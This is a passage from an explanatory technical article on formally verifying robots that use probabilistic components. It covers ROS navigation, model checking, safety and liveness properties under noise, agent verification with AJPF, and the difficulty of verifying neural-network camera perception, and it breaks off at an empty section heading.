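# Formal verification of robots with probabilistic components: model checking, determinism and verified supervisors

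## Which parts of a robot behave probabilistically, and what does verification ask of them?

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to show that a program or machine meets its specification. Engineers use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Autonomous robots are harder to verify because they rely on estimates. A robot driving itself through a building must estimate from its sensors where it is and what is in its way, and these estimates differ slightly from one run to the next. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) surveyed the field in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* and argued for formal methods because testing and simulation alone do not give enough evidence to certify such machines.

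### One cycle of a mobile robot

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. Each program is called a node, and each named message channel is called a topic. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) list the nodes of a four-wheeled robot they set up for inspection work at nuclear sites. The robot's cycle begins with a lidar, which measures distances by laser and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. One node flattens the cloud into a two-dimensional scan. Another estimates from the scans how far the robot has moved (odometry), and a map server loads a fixed map of the building.

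The robot now has to locate itself on the map. The `amcl` node does this with a particle filter, using the form that *Monte Carlo Localization* (Fox, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) introduced for robots. The filter keeps a large set of weighted guesses, or particles, each a possible position and heading. When the robot moves, the filter builds a new set by repeatedly drawing an old guess at random, favouring those with a high weight, and shifting it by the measured movement plus a random error. When a sensor reading arrives, the filter multiplies each guess's weight by the likelihood of getting that reading from that position and heading, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Guesses that fit the readings badly gradually disappear. Fox and colleagues also add a few new random guesses at each step so that a lost robot can recover. In their office-building example, the guesses started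 out spread over all the free space, narrowed to two similar-looking places after about a metre of driving, and settled on the right one about two metres later.

Fox and colleagues got the best accuracy with between 1,000 and 5,000 guesses, because a smaller set approximates poorly and a larger one takes too long to process. Nav2's *AMCL*, the version for the newer ROS 2, keeps between 500 and 2,000 by default.

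The node `move_base` can plan once it has a position, a map and a goal. It maintains costmaps, which are grids of the floor that assign higher values to cells on or near an obstacle. A global planner searches the grid for a route to the goal with a low total value. One common planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, as Zheng explains in *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017). A local planner then chooses the robot's next movement. The nuclear robot uses the Dynamic Window Approach, which lists combinations of forward speed and turning rate that the robot can reach in the next time interval, simulates each a few seconds ahead, and discards any that hit an obstacle. It scores the rest by their distance from the global route, their distance from the goal and the obstacle values along the way. Zheng used 20 forward speeds and 40 turning rates, which makes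 800 candidates a round. `move_base` publishes the best-scoring candidate as a velocity command on the topic `/cmd_vel`, the wheels turn, and the cycle starts again with a new scan.

This robot finds obstacles with its lidar. A robot that uses a camera needs one more step near the start of the cycle, usually a neural network that turns the image into something the planner can use, such as "obstacle ahead" or an estimate of position.

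### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People call much of this software probabilistic, but the word covers three different things.

Some algorithms, such as the particle filter, draw random numbers, so two runs on the same recorded scans can give slightly different positions. In Nav2's *AMCL*, setting `random_seed` to a fixed value makes runs repeatable because the random number generator produces the same sequence every time. By default the seed comes from the clock. Some path planners draw random numbers too. The rapidly-exploring random tree, which LaValle introduced in *Rapidly-Exploring Random Trees*, grows a tree of reachable positions by picking random points and extending the tree a little way towards each. The probabilistic roadmap joins random points into a network of collision-free paths, then looks for the shortest path through it. *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion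 Planning* (2011) describes these two as arguably the most influential planners of their type.

The Dynamic Window Approach also takes "samples", but as Zheng describes it, these are discrete steps through the range of possible velocities rather than random draws. Given the same costmap, position and speed, it should return the same command. Benjumea and colleagues still count it among the robot's probabilistic methods. They attribute its occasional unsafe motions to sensor noise, localisation errors and unexpected surroundings, so on their account the variation comes from the input data.

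A trained neural network is different again. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it is an ordinary function: the same image gives the same output. What varies is the image. A chair in morning light and the same chair in the evening produce different pixels, and the network may recognise one and miss the other. If a manufacturer reports that a network finds obstacles 95% of the time, the percentage describes a collection of images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives this an exact form:

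$$\alpha(s, s_{est}) = \Pr_{img \sim c(s)}[\,p(img) = s_{est}\,]$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $c(s)$ is the probability distribution over images the camera might deliver in that state, and $p$ is the network. The formula gives the probability that the network outputs $s_{est}$ when the true state is $s$, and only the image is random.

The same input does not always produce exactly the same output. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms, and graphics processors use different orders. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), repeated runs on one device normally agree, but runs on different types of processor are not guaranteed to. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists other causes, including software that picks its algorithm automatically. These differences are usually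 tiny, but one could change how a robot classifies an image on the border between "obstacle" and "clear".

The remaining meaning is noise in the sensor or the world. Wheels slip and lenses blur. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) keeps this apart from the software by splitting the robot's loop into three equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k), \qquad u_k = h(y_k)$$

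The state $x$ holds values such as position and speed, $y$ is the measurement (an image or a lidar scan), and $u$ is the command to the robot. The paper breaks $g$ into a known part, what an ideal sensor would read, and an unknown part that adds the noise of the real environment. $h$ is a plain function that contains all the perception and control software. As an example of the noise, Zheng reports that the local costmap comes out slightly different each time a robot enters a doorway, which can be enough to change the path. In Zheng's laboratory, the robot also sometimes drove into a thin stick that held a door open, because it failed to detect the stick.

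In a working robot, several sources of probabilistic behavior act together, and an engineer may not need to separate them. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats the sensor and neural network as a single unit that maps the true state to a probability for each possible output. It estimates those probabilities from recorded sensor readings. A probabilistic component is any part of the robot that uses randomness or whose errors only statistics can describe.

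### Proofs, models and counterexamples

One of the two main ways to verify a system is deductive proof, in which a person or a program uses axioms and rules of inference to derive the desired property from a description of the system. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall in *Model Checking* that researchers wrote such proofs by hand from the 1960s on, and that even a short program might need a long proof. Newer tools automate much of this work. For example, the programming language Dafny has a built-in prover that runs while the programmer types and flags whatever it cannot prove.

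Model checking replaces the proof with a search. Its usual input is a transition system, which consists of a set $S$ of states, a relation $R \subseteq S \times S$ of allowed steps between them, and a labelling $L$ that attaches to each state the facts true in it, such as "stopped". Every state has at least one next step. The model checker searches every behaviour of the model for one that breaks the stated property. If it finds one, most tools print it as a counterexample, a run of the system that exhibits the failure. Clarke and colleagues write that some people use model checking just for this feature, since a counterexample shows an engineer where to look for the bug.

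Real navigation software can be modelled this way. In *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues translated four navigation modules of a wheeled robot into a model with exact timings. The activity that drives the robot to a goal has separate states for reading the map and position, computing a speed, and sending that speed to the motors. From the "compute speed" state, it can send the speed, finish, or handle a blocked path. Each state also has a maximum execution time, such as 200 milliseconds for computing a speed. When a property fails, the model-checking tool produces a timed trace that an engineer can replay in a simulator.

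The number of states is the main practical obstacle. If $n$ processes have $m$ states each, the whole system may have $m^n$ states. According to Clarke and colleagues, simple state-by-state search can handle about a million. For bigger systems, engineers represent large sets of states compactly or leave detail out of the model. The search checks the model, so its result applies to the robot only as far as the model describes the robot correctly.

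### "Always" and "eventually"

Specifications of this kind use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "always", so G ¬collision means that the robot never collides. F means "eventually", so F at_goal means that the robot eventually reaches its goal. ROS Wiki's *move_base* page similarly states that, if nothing else in the building moves, the planning node will eventually bring the robot close enough to its goal or signal failure.

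G ¬collision is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. F at_goal is a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. If a run violates a safety property, it does so within finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property has no such point of failure, because the robot may still reach the goal however long it has waited in the corridor. The paper also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An engineer generally wants some of each, because a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, as the software newsletter Computer Things points out, but never reaches the goal.

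The two operators can be combined, as in the formula G(too_close → F stopped), which Benjumea and colleagues use for their robot. It means that whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually stops. In Alpern and Schneider's terms this is a liveness property, not a safety property, because no finite delay violates it. Adding a deadline, such as "stops within 200 milliseconds", makes it a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the deadline passes. Foughali and colleagues check deadlines by adding an observer to the model, a small process that enters an error state when the required event comes too late. The model checker then only has to show that no run reaches the error state.

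### Three camera frames before an obstacle

In a small example that combines these pieces, a robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. On the way, its camera takes three frames, and a neural network labels each one "obstacle" or "clear". The robot brakes to a stop as soon as the network labels a frame "obstacle", and it still has room to stop if it brakes after the third frame. If the network labels all three "clear", the robot drives on and hits the obstacle.

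As a transition system this takes five states:

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Approach 1 | First frame about to arrive | Stopped, Approach 2 |
| Approach 2 | One frame labelled "clear" | Stopped, Approach 3 |
| Approach 3 | Two frames labelled "clear" | Stopped, Collision |
| Stopped | Robot at rest before the obstacle | Stopped |
| Collision | Robot has hit the obstacle | Collision |

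The robot has four possible runs, three that end in a stop and one that ends in a collision, and the property to check is G ¬collision. The network may well be a fixed function, but whether it labels a given frame "clear" depends on the light, angle and blur in that frame, which the table omits. The table also omits the probability of each step; adding these probabilities would make it a Markov chain.

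### The Safe-ROS argument

Benjumea and colleagues argue that components such as camera image processing and path planning are hard to verify because their results are approximate, while "traditional model checking assumes deterministic behaviour", meaning that each state has exactly one possible next step. They propose verifying a supervisor instead, a simple, separate part that watches the robot and can override its commands. They claim that critical safety properties then hold even if the components under it behave probabilistically. Does model checking really assume determinism, and what must be true of the supervisor and the robot around it for the guarantee to hold?

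## Does model checking assume deterministic behaviour?

The claim that model checking assumes deterministic behaviour is false if taken literally. A model checker's transition relation can give a state several next steps, and each approach state in the three-frame example has two.

Model checking was developed for concurrent systems, which can behave in many ways. Clarke and colleagues call these systems "typically nondeterministic", and their examples include operating systems, banking networks and communication protocols. When two programs run at once, the programmer cannot predict which will execute its next instruction first. For example, two programs might share a printer that only one may use at a time. Each program checks that the printer is free, marks it as taken, and prints. This fails if both programs check before either has marked the printer, and a tester could run the pair thousands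 of times without hitting that order. A model checker goes through all the orders, so it finds the one that fails.

The specification languages also allow for more than one possible future. Computation tree logic, a standard one, puts A ("for all futures") or E ("for some future") in front of operators such as F ("eventually"). AF p means that p is inevitable, and EF p means that p is possible. A deterministic system has only one future from each state, so the two formulas would always agree and having both would be redundant.

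A nondeterministic model, unlike a probabilistic one, lists the possible next steps without assigning them probabilities, so two possible steps are not assumed to be equally likely. Engineers use nondeterminism when they do not know the probabilities or when someone else controls the choice. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses it for a moving obstacle that may or may not slow down, and for a position sensor whose exact reading does not matter as long as it stays within a known error range. A proof that covers every reading in that range may not need redoing when someone mounts a better sensor. In models of computer security, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), nondeterminism represents whatever an attacker might do, while probability describes things like randomly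 generated keys.

What classical model checking lacks is probability. It can show that a failure is possible or impossible, but not how likely it is. (Probabilistic model checkers, which grew out of research in the 1980s, do calculate likelihoods.)

### The three frames with numbers

A classical model checker given the five-state table and the property G ¬collision finds the property false. Its counterexample is the path Approach 1, Approach 2, Approach 3, Collision, which is three misses in a row.

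Now suppose that the network misses the obstacle in 1% of frames, and that a miss on one frame makes a miss on the next no more likely, which is doubtful for pictures taken moments apart. Each step then has a probability, and the table becomes a Markov chain:

| Outcome | Classical result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after frame 1 | Possible | 0.99 |
| Stop after frame 2 | Possible | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
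| Stop after frame 3 | Possible | 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000099 |
| Collision | Possible | 0.01³ = 0.000001 |

The chance of a collision is one in a million per approach, so a robot that made a thousand such approaches a day would hit something about once every thousand days. If the network missed half of all frames, the chance would be one in eight, but classical model checking would still find the robot unsafe and give the same path as evidence.

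A classical check can still be useful here if the engineer adds an assumption about the network. If the network always labels at least one of the three frames "obstacle", every remaining run ends in a stop and the property holds. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates this step. The method first confirms that the rest of the system is safe with perfect perception. It then computes, without using probabilities, the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe, which is the one that rules out no more than necessary. The assumption still needs support, and the paper uses it to monitor the network while the system runs and to derive requirements for training and testing.

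### When "never" and "with probability 1" mean the same

For safety properties, leaving out the probabilities costs less than it seems to. Take a Markov chain with finitely many states, keep every step whose probability is above zero, and delete the numbers. The result is an ordinary transition system. A safety property holds with probability 1 in the chain exactly when it holds on every path of that transition system:

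$$\Pr(\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}) = 1 \iff \text{every path satisfies } \mathsf{G}\,\mathit{safe}$$

Katoen (2011), in *PCTL Expressiveness*, gives a short proof. If every path is safe, no unsafe runs exist, so the probability of an unsafe run is 0. For the other direction, suppose that some path is unsafe. It reaches a bad state after finitely many steps, passing through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$. The probability that a run from $s_0$ begins with exactly these steps is

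$$P(s_0,s_1)\cdot P(s_1,s_2)\cdots P(s_{n-1},s_n)$$

This is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Every run that begins this way is unsafe. The probability of an unsafe run is therefore at least this product, and the property holds with probability below 1.

In the three-frame example, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, so G ¬collision holds with probability 0.999999. The argument applies to every safety property, not just those of the form "never enter this state", because any violation of a safety property occurs within a finite number of steps.

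In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) use the same fact for Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker picks an action and chance settles the outcome. They note that for safety, one can treat chance as an opponent who always picks the worst possible step, so it matters only which steps are possible, not how probable they are.

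To prove that a robot never collides, an engineer needs a model that includes everything that can happen, but not the network's miss rate. If a classical model checker finds no path to a collision, the probability of a collision in the model is zero at any miss rate. If it finds one, the probability is above zero, but could be anywhere from one in a billion to nearly one. The result does not apply to the real robot if the model omits a step the robot can take, however rare.

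### "Eventually" is different

The equivalence fails for liveness properties. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability of $n$ tails in a row is $(1/2)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the coin eventually lands heads with probability 1. But the transition system contains the path on which the coin lands tails forever, and a classical model checker would report that path as a counterexample to F heads.

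Katoen's proof does not apply here because no finite run of tails violates the property. Only the infinite run of tails violates it, and that run has probability zero.

Chatterjee and colleagues use a card game to illustrate the difference between winning with probability 1 and winning on every possible run. Someone removes one card from a deck of 52, and the player has to name it. On each turn the player can either look at the top card and reshuffle, or make a single guess that ends the game. The player can win with probability 1 by looking until 51 different cards have appeared, which takes about 230 looks on average, and then naming the missing one. But a card still in the deck could stay hidden forever, and on that run the player never guesses.

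Robots can have the same problem. Suppose a stop command travels over a radio link that randomly loses half of all messages, and the sender repeats the command until one gets through. "The robot eventually stops" has probability 1, but it is false on the path where the link loses every message. With a deadline of ten messages, the requirement becomes a safety property and the two approaches agree again, because the link can lose ten messages in a row, with probability 1 in 1,024, and the robot can therefore miss its deadline.

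The usual fix is a fairness condition, which makes the model checker ignore certain unrealistic paths. In Katoen's version, if a path visits a state infinitely often, it must also take each of that state's possible next steps infinitely often. This excludes the all-tails path. Katoen shows that in a finite Markov chain, an "eventually" property holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on every fair path, so a classical tool with fairness conditions can check whether the probability is 1 without knowing the transition probabilities.

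In a system with infinitely many states, whether an event has probability 1 can depend on the values of the transition probabilities. For example, suppose a marker moves along the points 0, 1, 2 and so on, going one point away from 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise one point back. Katoen shows that it eventually reaches 0 with probability 1 if $p$ is at most one half, but not if $p$ is larger. At $p = 3/4$, a marker that starts on point 1 reaches 0 with probability one third. The possible steps are the same in both cases, so every classical formula has the same truth value in both.

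A positive result is always reliable, because a safety or liveness property that holds on every path also holds with probability 1. Only a negative result for a liveness property can be misleading, because the path that violates the property may have probability 0.

### Why proofs need bounded noise

An engineer can write down every possible step in the three-frame model, but sensor noise is harder to list. Engineers often describe it with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which makes large errors unlikely. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that this noise has no absolute bound, so an error of any size is possible.

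Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a very small example. A point on a line should stay between −1 and 1. At each time step $k$ the controller chooses where to send it, and noise shifts it from there:

$$x_{k+1} = u_k + d_k, \qquad d_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The controller's best strategy is to aim for the middle, $u_k = 0$, at every step. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 still pushes the point out of the interval about 32% of the time, so the chance of staying inside for ten steps is about 2%. Better hardware only delays the failure. If the noise were five times smaller, the chance of leaving the interval would be about one in 1.7 million per step, and at ten steps a second the point would still leave after about two days on average. With a fixed chance of failure $\varepsilon > 0$ per step, the chance of surviving $K$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^K$,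 which goes to zero as $K$ grows.

Almost any "never" property about a robot's position or speed fails if unbounded noise acts on the motion, because the noise can push the robot into any region with some probability, including the region where the obstacle stands. The properties that still hold are those noise cannot affect, such as a program never sending a nonzero speed after a stop request.

So anyone who wants a proof has to assume the noise is bounded. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that most existing work on safe controllers under uncertainty assumes disturbances with known bounds, but that standard methods for estimating a robot's position, such as Kalman filtering, naturally produce potentially unbounded errors.

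Mitsch and colleagues show what such a proof looks like. In one of their models, the measured position may differ from the true position by any amount up to a maximum $\Delta_p$, with no probabilities attached to the possible errors. The robot may choose a new speed and curve only if the obstacle is far enough away, and otherwise it brakes or stays put. With $d$ for the larger of the measured distances along the two axes of the floor, the condition is

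$$d > \Delta_p + \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{vV}{b} + \left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left((v+V)\,\varepsilon + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed, $b$ its braking power, $A$ its greatest acceleration and $V$ the obstacle's greatest speed, while $\varepsilon$ now stands for the robot's reaction time. The required distance is the sum of the location error, the robot's braking distance, the distance the obstacle can move towards the robot while it brakes, and a last term that covers what both may do before the robot reacts. The authors used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a robot following this rule is never moving when a collision happens. For a robot at 1 metre per second and a stationary obstacle, with $b = 2$ and $A = 1$ metre per second squared, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a location error of up to 5 centimetres, the required distance is about 46 centimetres.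 Each extra centimetre of possible location error adds a centimetre to the required distance.

The value of $\Delta_p$ comes from a sensor's specification or from measurements, and the proof depends on it. Mitsch and colleagues allow other error models only if they are clipped to a guaranteed interval, because the proof must cover every possible reading, however improbable. They add that if the interval holds only with some probability, the same is true of the safety guarantee. Suppose that the error along one axis is Gaussian and an engineer sets $\Delta_p$ at three standard deviations. About one reading in 370 then falls outside the limit, or one every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. At six standard deviations, it would be about one every 18 months, if the error follows the bell curve that far out. A reading outside the limit does not necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer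 covers the robot when one occurs.

The alternative is to calculate the risk of failure over a limited time instead of proving that failure never happens. Cosner and colleagues bound the probability that a system leaves its safe region within $K$ steps, and *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) calls this approach promising. Cosner and colleagues consider worst-case methods too cautious because real disturbances are seldom adversarial, but acknowledge that their own method gives no absolute guarantee.

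### The model checker behind the claim

Benjumea and colleagues probably meant the narrower claim they make shortly after the sentence about determinism, that AJPF, the model checker they used, does not support probabilities. That claim is true. They also write that a fully deterministic model is infeasible because sensor data vary. That is a good reason not to use a deterministic model, but a nondeterministic one can easily include varying data.

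AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) checks agents, which here are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and plans. It needs no separate model of the agent because it runs the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine and explores every possible execution. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) explain in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that AJPF treats a random choice in the program as a branch and follows both sides, however likely each one is. AJPF therefore loses the probabilities, but it does explore varying inputs, as it did with the simulated inputs of the Safe-ROS agent.

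Fisher and colleagues turn this into a general method. They list every perception the agent can receive from the rest of the system, then use AJPF to check the agent in an unrestricted environment, where any combination of these perceptions may arrive. Afterwards, they can add anything they know about the real environment as a logical statement and use it to derive further properties. When that knowledge improves, they only have to revise the statement.

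One of their examples is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. At each location it either detects a survivor or does not, and AJPF tries both. The property to check is

$$\mathsf{G}\,(B\,\mathit{can\_leave} \rightarrow (B\,\mathit{found} \lor B\,\mathit{area\_empty}))$$

where $B$ means "the robot believes". If the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, for instance because rubble hides the survivor. With the extra assumptions that the sensors detect people accurately and the motors work, the authors can conclude that the robot really finds the person or the area really is empty.

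In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe verifying what the agent believes and chooses, instead of the usual requirement that nothing bad ever happens. The guarantee therefore covers the agent's decisions and leaves their effects in the world to other methods. They defend this restriction by arguing that a model of the whole robot and its surroundings would contain many assumptions that its users never see.

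The search can still become large, because an agent with ten yes-or-no perceptions can receive any of 1,024 combinations at every step. The method is practical because such agents rarely use raw sensor values. According to Fisher and colleagues, the agent usually gets a simple alert when a value passes a threshold, and lower-level software handles the exact numbers.

It also finds real bugs. Fisher and colleagues checked an agent that controls a satellite and should return it to its path after a fault, such as a broken fuel line, knocks it off course. No one can prove that the satellite always stays on its path, since that would require assuming too much about space. They tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, it always gets back eventually. The proof failed because the agent could try to go to two places at once if a request to move elsewhere arrived at the wrong moment.

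An unrestricted environment is more useful for Safe-ROS than the remark about determinism suggests. If the list of perceptions is complete and an agent's property holds for every combination of them, it holds with probability 1, whatever the error rates of the software that produces the perceptions. However, the method cannot compare risks. Fisher and colleagues would also like to prove that an agent never picks an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options, so they put uncertainty and probability at the top of their future work.

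## Why is camera image processing hard to model formally?

An agent can decide correctly for every combination of perceptions and still drive into someone if its camera software misses the person. Proving that the software never misses a person is hard for three reasons. Nobody can state exactly what "a person is in view" means for an array of pixels. There are far too many possible images to check one by one. A proof about the whole robot also needs a model of the camera, the light and the scene.

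### No definition over pixels

A programmer can specify in one line that a sorting program's output must contain the same items as its input, in increasing order. This specification applies to any sorting program, whatever method it uses. Nobody has such a line for "a person is in view". To a program, an image is a list of numbers, and a specification would have to pick out the lists that show a person, including someone crouching, half hidden behind a cabinet or wearing a protective suit, and exclude those that show only a poster or a coat on a hook. A formula that did this correctly would itself be a perfect detector, and engineers could run it instead of the network.

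Requirements are much easier to write for the whole vehicle than for its image processing. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that a "lane" is hard to define by thresholds on pixel brightness, while everyone knows what a lane-keeping car must do. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that requirements such as collision avoidance concern objects, space and time rather than pixels.

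Developers have no formal rule for recognising a person in an image, so they train the network on photographs that people have labelled as containing a person or not. Even 10,000 labelled images give the right answers only for those images and don't specify the answer for a new one.

### Too many images

The aircraft-taxiing network in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 360 × 200 × 3 = 216,000 numbers. With 256 levels for each number, the count of possible images is

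$$256^{216{,}000} = 2^{1{,}728{,}000} \approx 10^{520{,}180}$$

Almost all of these images are noise that no camera would record. Nobody has a formula that separates the realistic images from the rest, which is the specification problem again. Verification tools therefore treat an image as a point in a space with 216,000 dimensions and reason about whole regions of that space instead of listing images.

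### Verifying a very small network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Take a network with two inputs, the brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1:

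$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The output $y$ is the contrast between the pixels. The network reports "edge" if $y$ is above 0.3 and "flat" otherwise. When both pixels measure 0.5, the answer is "flat". Does it stay "flat" if each pixel may change by up to 0.1?

1. **Bound the inputs.** Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
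2. **Propagate the bounds.** The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does $x_2 - x_1$. After the ReLU, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2, so $y$ lies between 0 and 0.4. This does not settle the question, because 0.4 is above the threshold.
3. **Split cases.** The bound of 0.4 assumes that both neurons reach 0.2 together, which would need $x_1$ to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y$ is at most 0.2. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y$ is again at most 0.2. The answer is therefore "flat" for every pair of values in the region.

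If the pixels could change by 0.2 instead, the property would be false. The input $x_1 = 0.7$, $x_2 = 0.3$ gives $y = 0.4$, and a tool would return that input as a counterexample.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Every neuron whose sum can be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Better bounds avoid most of this work. When $d = x_1 - x_2$ is between −0.2 and 0.2, the straight line $0.1 + 0.5d$ never falls below $h_1$, and $0.1 - 0.5d$ never falls below $h_2$. Adding the two lines cancels $d$ and gives $y \le 0.2$ without any split. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best tools combine linear bounds of this kind with case splitting and run on graphics processors.

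Deciding exactly whether some input in a region makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why this is difficult by translating instances of the logic problem 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and the problem is to find values that satisfy them all. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the network can produce a certain output only if the formula has a solution. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and does not show that the problem needs exponential time. Four tools solved all of the benchmark's 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables.

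### What local robustness proves

The question about the two pixels is an example of local robustness, the property that most of these tools were built to check. For an image $x_0$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it requires that every image $x$ with

$$|x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } i$$

gets the same label as $x_0$. The property is popular because it needs no definition of a person. It compares the network only with its own answer on $x_0$. If the network misses the person in $x_0$, a proof of robustness shows that it misses them in all the neighbouring images too.

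The proof also covers very little of the input space. If each value in a 360 by 200 colour image may move up or down by one level, the proof covers about $3^{216{,}000} \approx 10^{103{,}058}$ images, or about one in every $10^{417{,}000}$ possible images.

Limits on how much each pixel can change also describe camera movement poorly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) observe in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel in the image. Pixel bounds wide enough to include the new view would also include so many meaningless images that a proof would be infeasible. Robustness to small pixel changes helps against sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but it doesn't cover the constant changes in a moving robot's viewpoint.

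### What the tools could handle in 2026

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A selection shows the range:

| Network's task | Parameters | Input values | Most questions settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
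| Recognise objects in a room as the camera moves very slightly | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Sort small photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet-16 has about 70% as many input values as the taxiing network, so a large image does not by itself make verification impossible. However, its benchmark has only 18 questions, and some of them allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign results are more worrying for anyone building a car, because no tool proved any robustness property, and the winning tool found 36 cases in which a bounded change to the pixels violated the property.

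The benchmark closest to a robot's obstacle detection uses a cut-down version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to verify is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object after any bounded change to the pixels. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one such network labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, and the tool could prove the correct label robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Even a verified detector is of little use to a robot if it is wrong on four images in ten.

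The verification tools can themselves have bugs. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. The organisers would like to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### The camera, the light and the scene

Network verification gives results about images, but a robot's safety depends on positions and speeds. To connect the two, a proof must specify which images the camera can produce from each position. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that no interpretable equation describes this relationship.

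Hsieh and colleagues write the camera as a function $s(x, e)$, where $x$ is the state of the vehicle and $e$ is everything else that affects the picture, such as lighting and the road surface. Engineers may not know everything that belongs in $e$, $e$ may change during the drive, and nobody knows exactly how it affects the image. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that trying to prove anything mathematically about $s$ makes no sense. The effect of $e$ can be large. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, the taxiing network's heading estimates were right for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

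The proof must also hold over many steps. At each step, a set of possible positions leads to a set of possible images, then to a set of commands, and then to a new set of positions. If the bounds are loose at one step, the next step starts from a larger set than necessary, and after a few steps the set may include a collision that could never happen.

The room benchmark in the table includes questions about camera shifts of up to 0.01 millimetres either way and turns of up to 0.00025 degrees. With shifts of that size, covering one metre of travel along a line would take 50,000 proofs, for a single room under a single light. A robot moving at one metre per second would pass through each proof's range in 20 microseconds.

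### Contracts for perception

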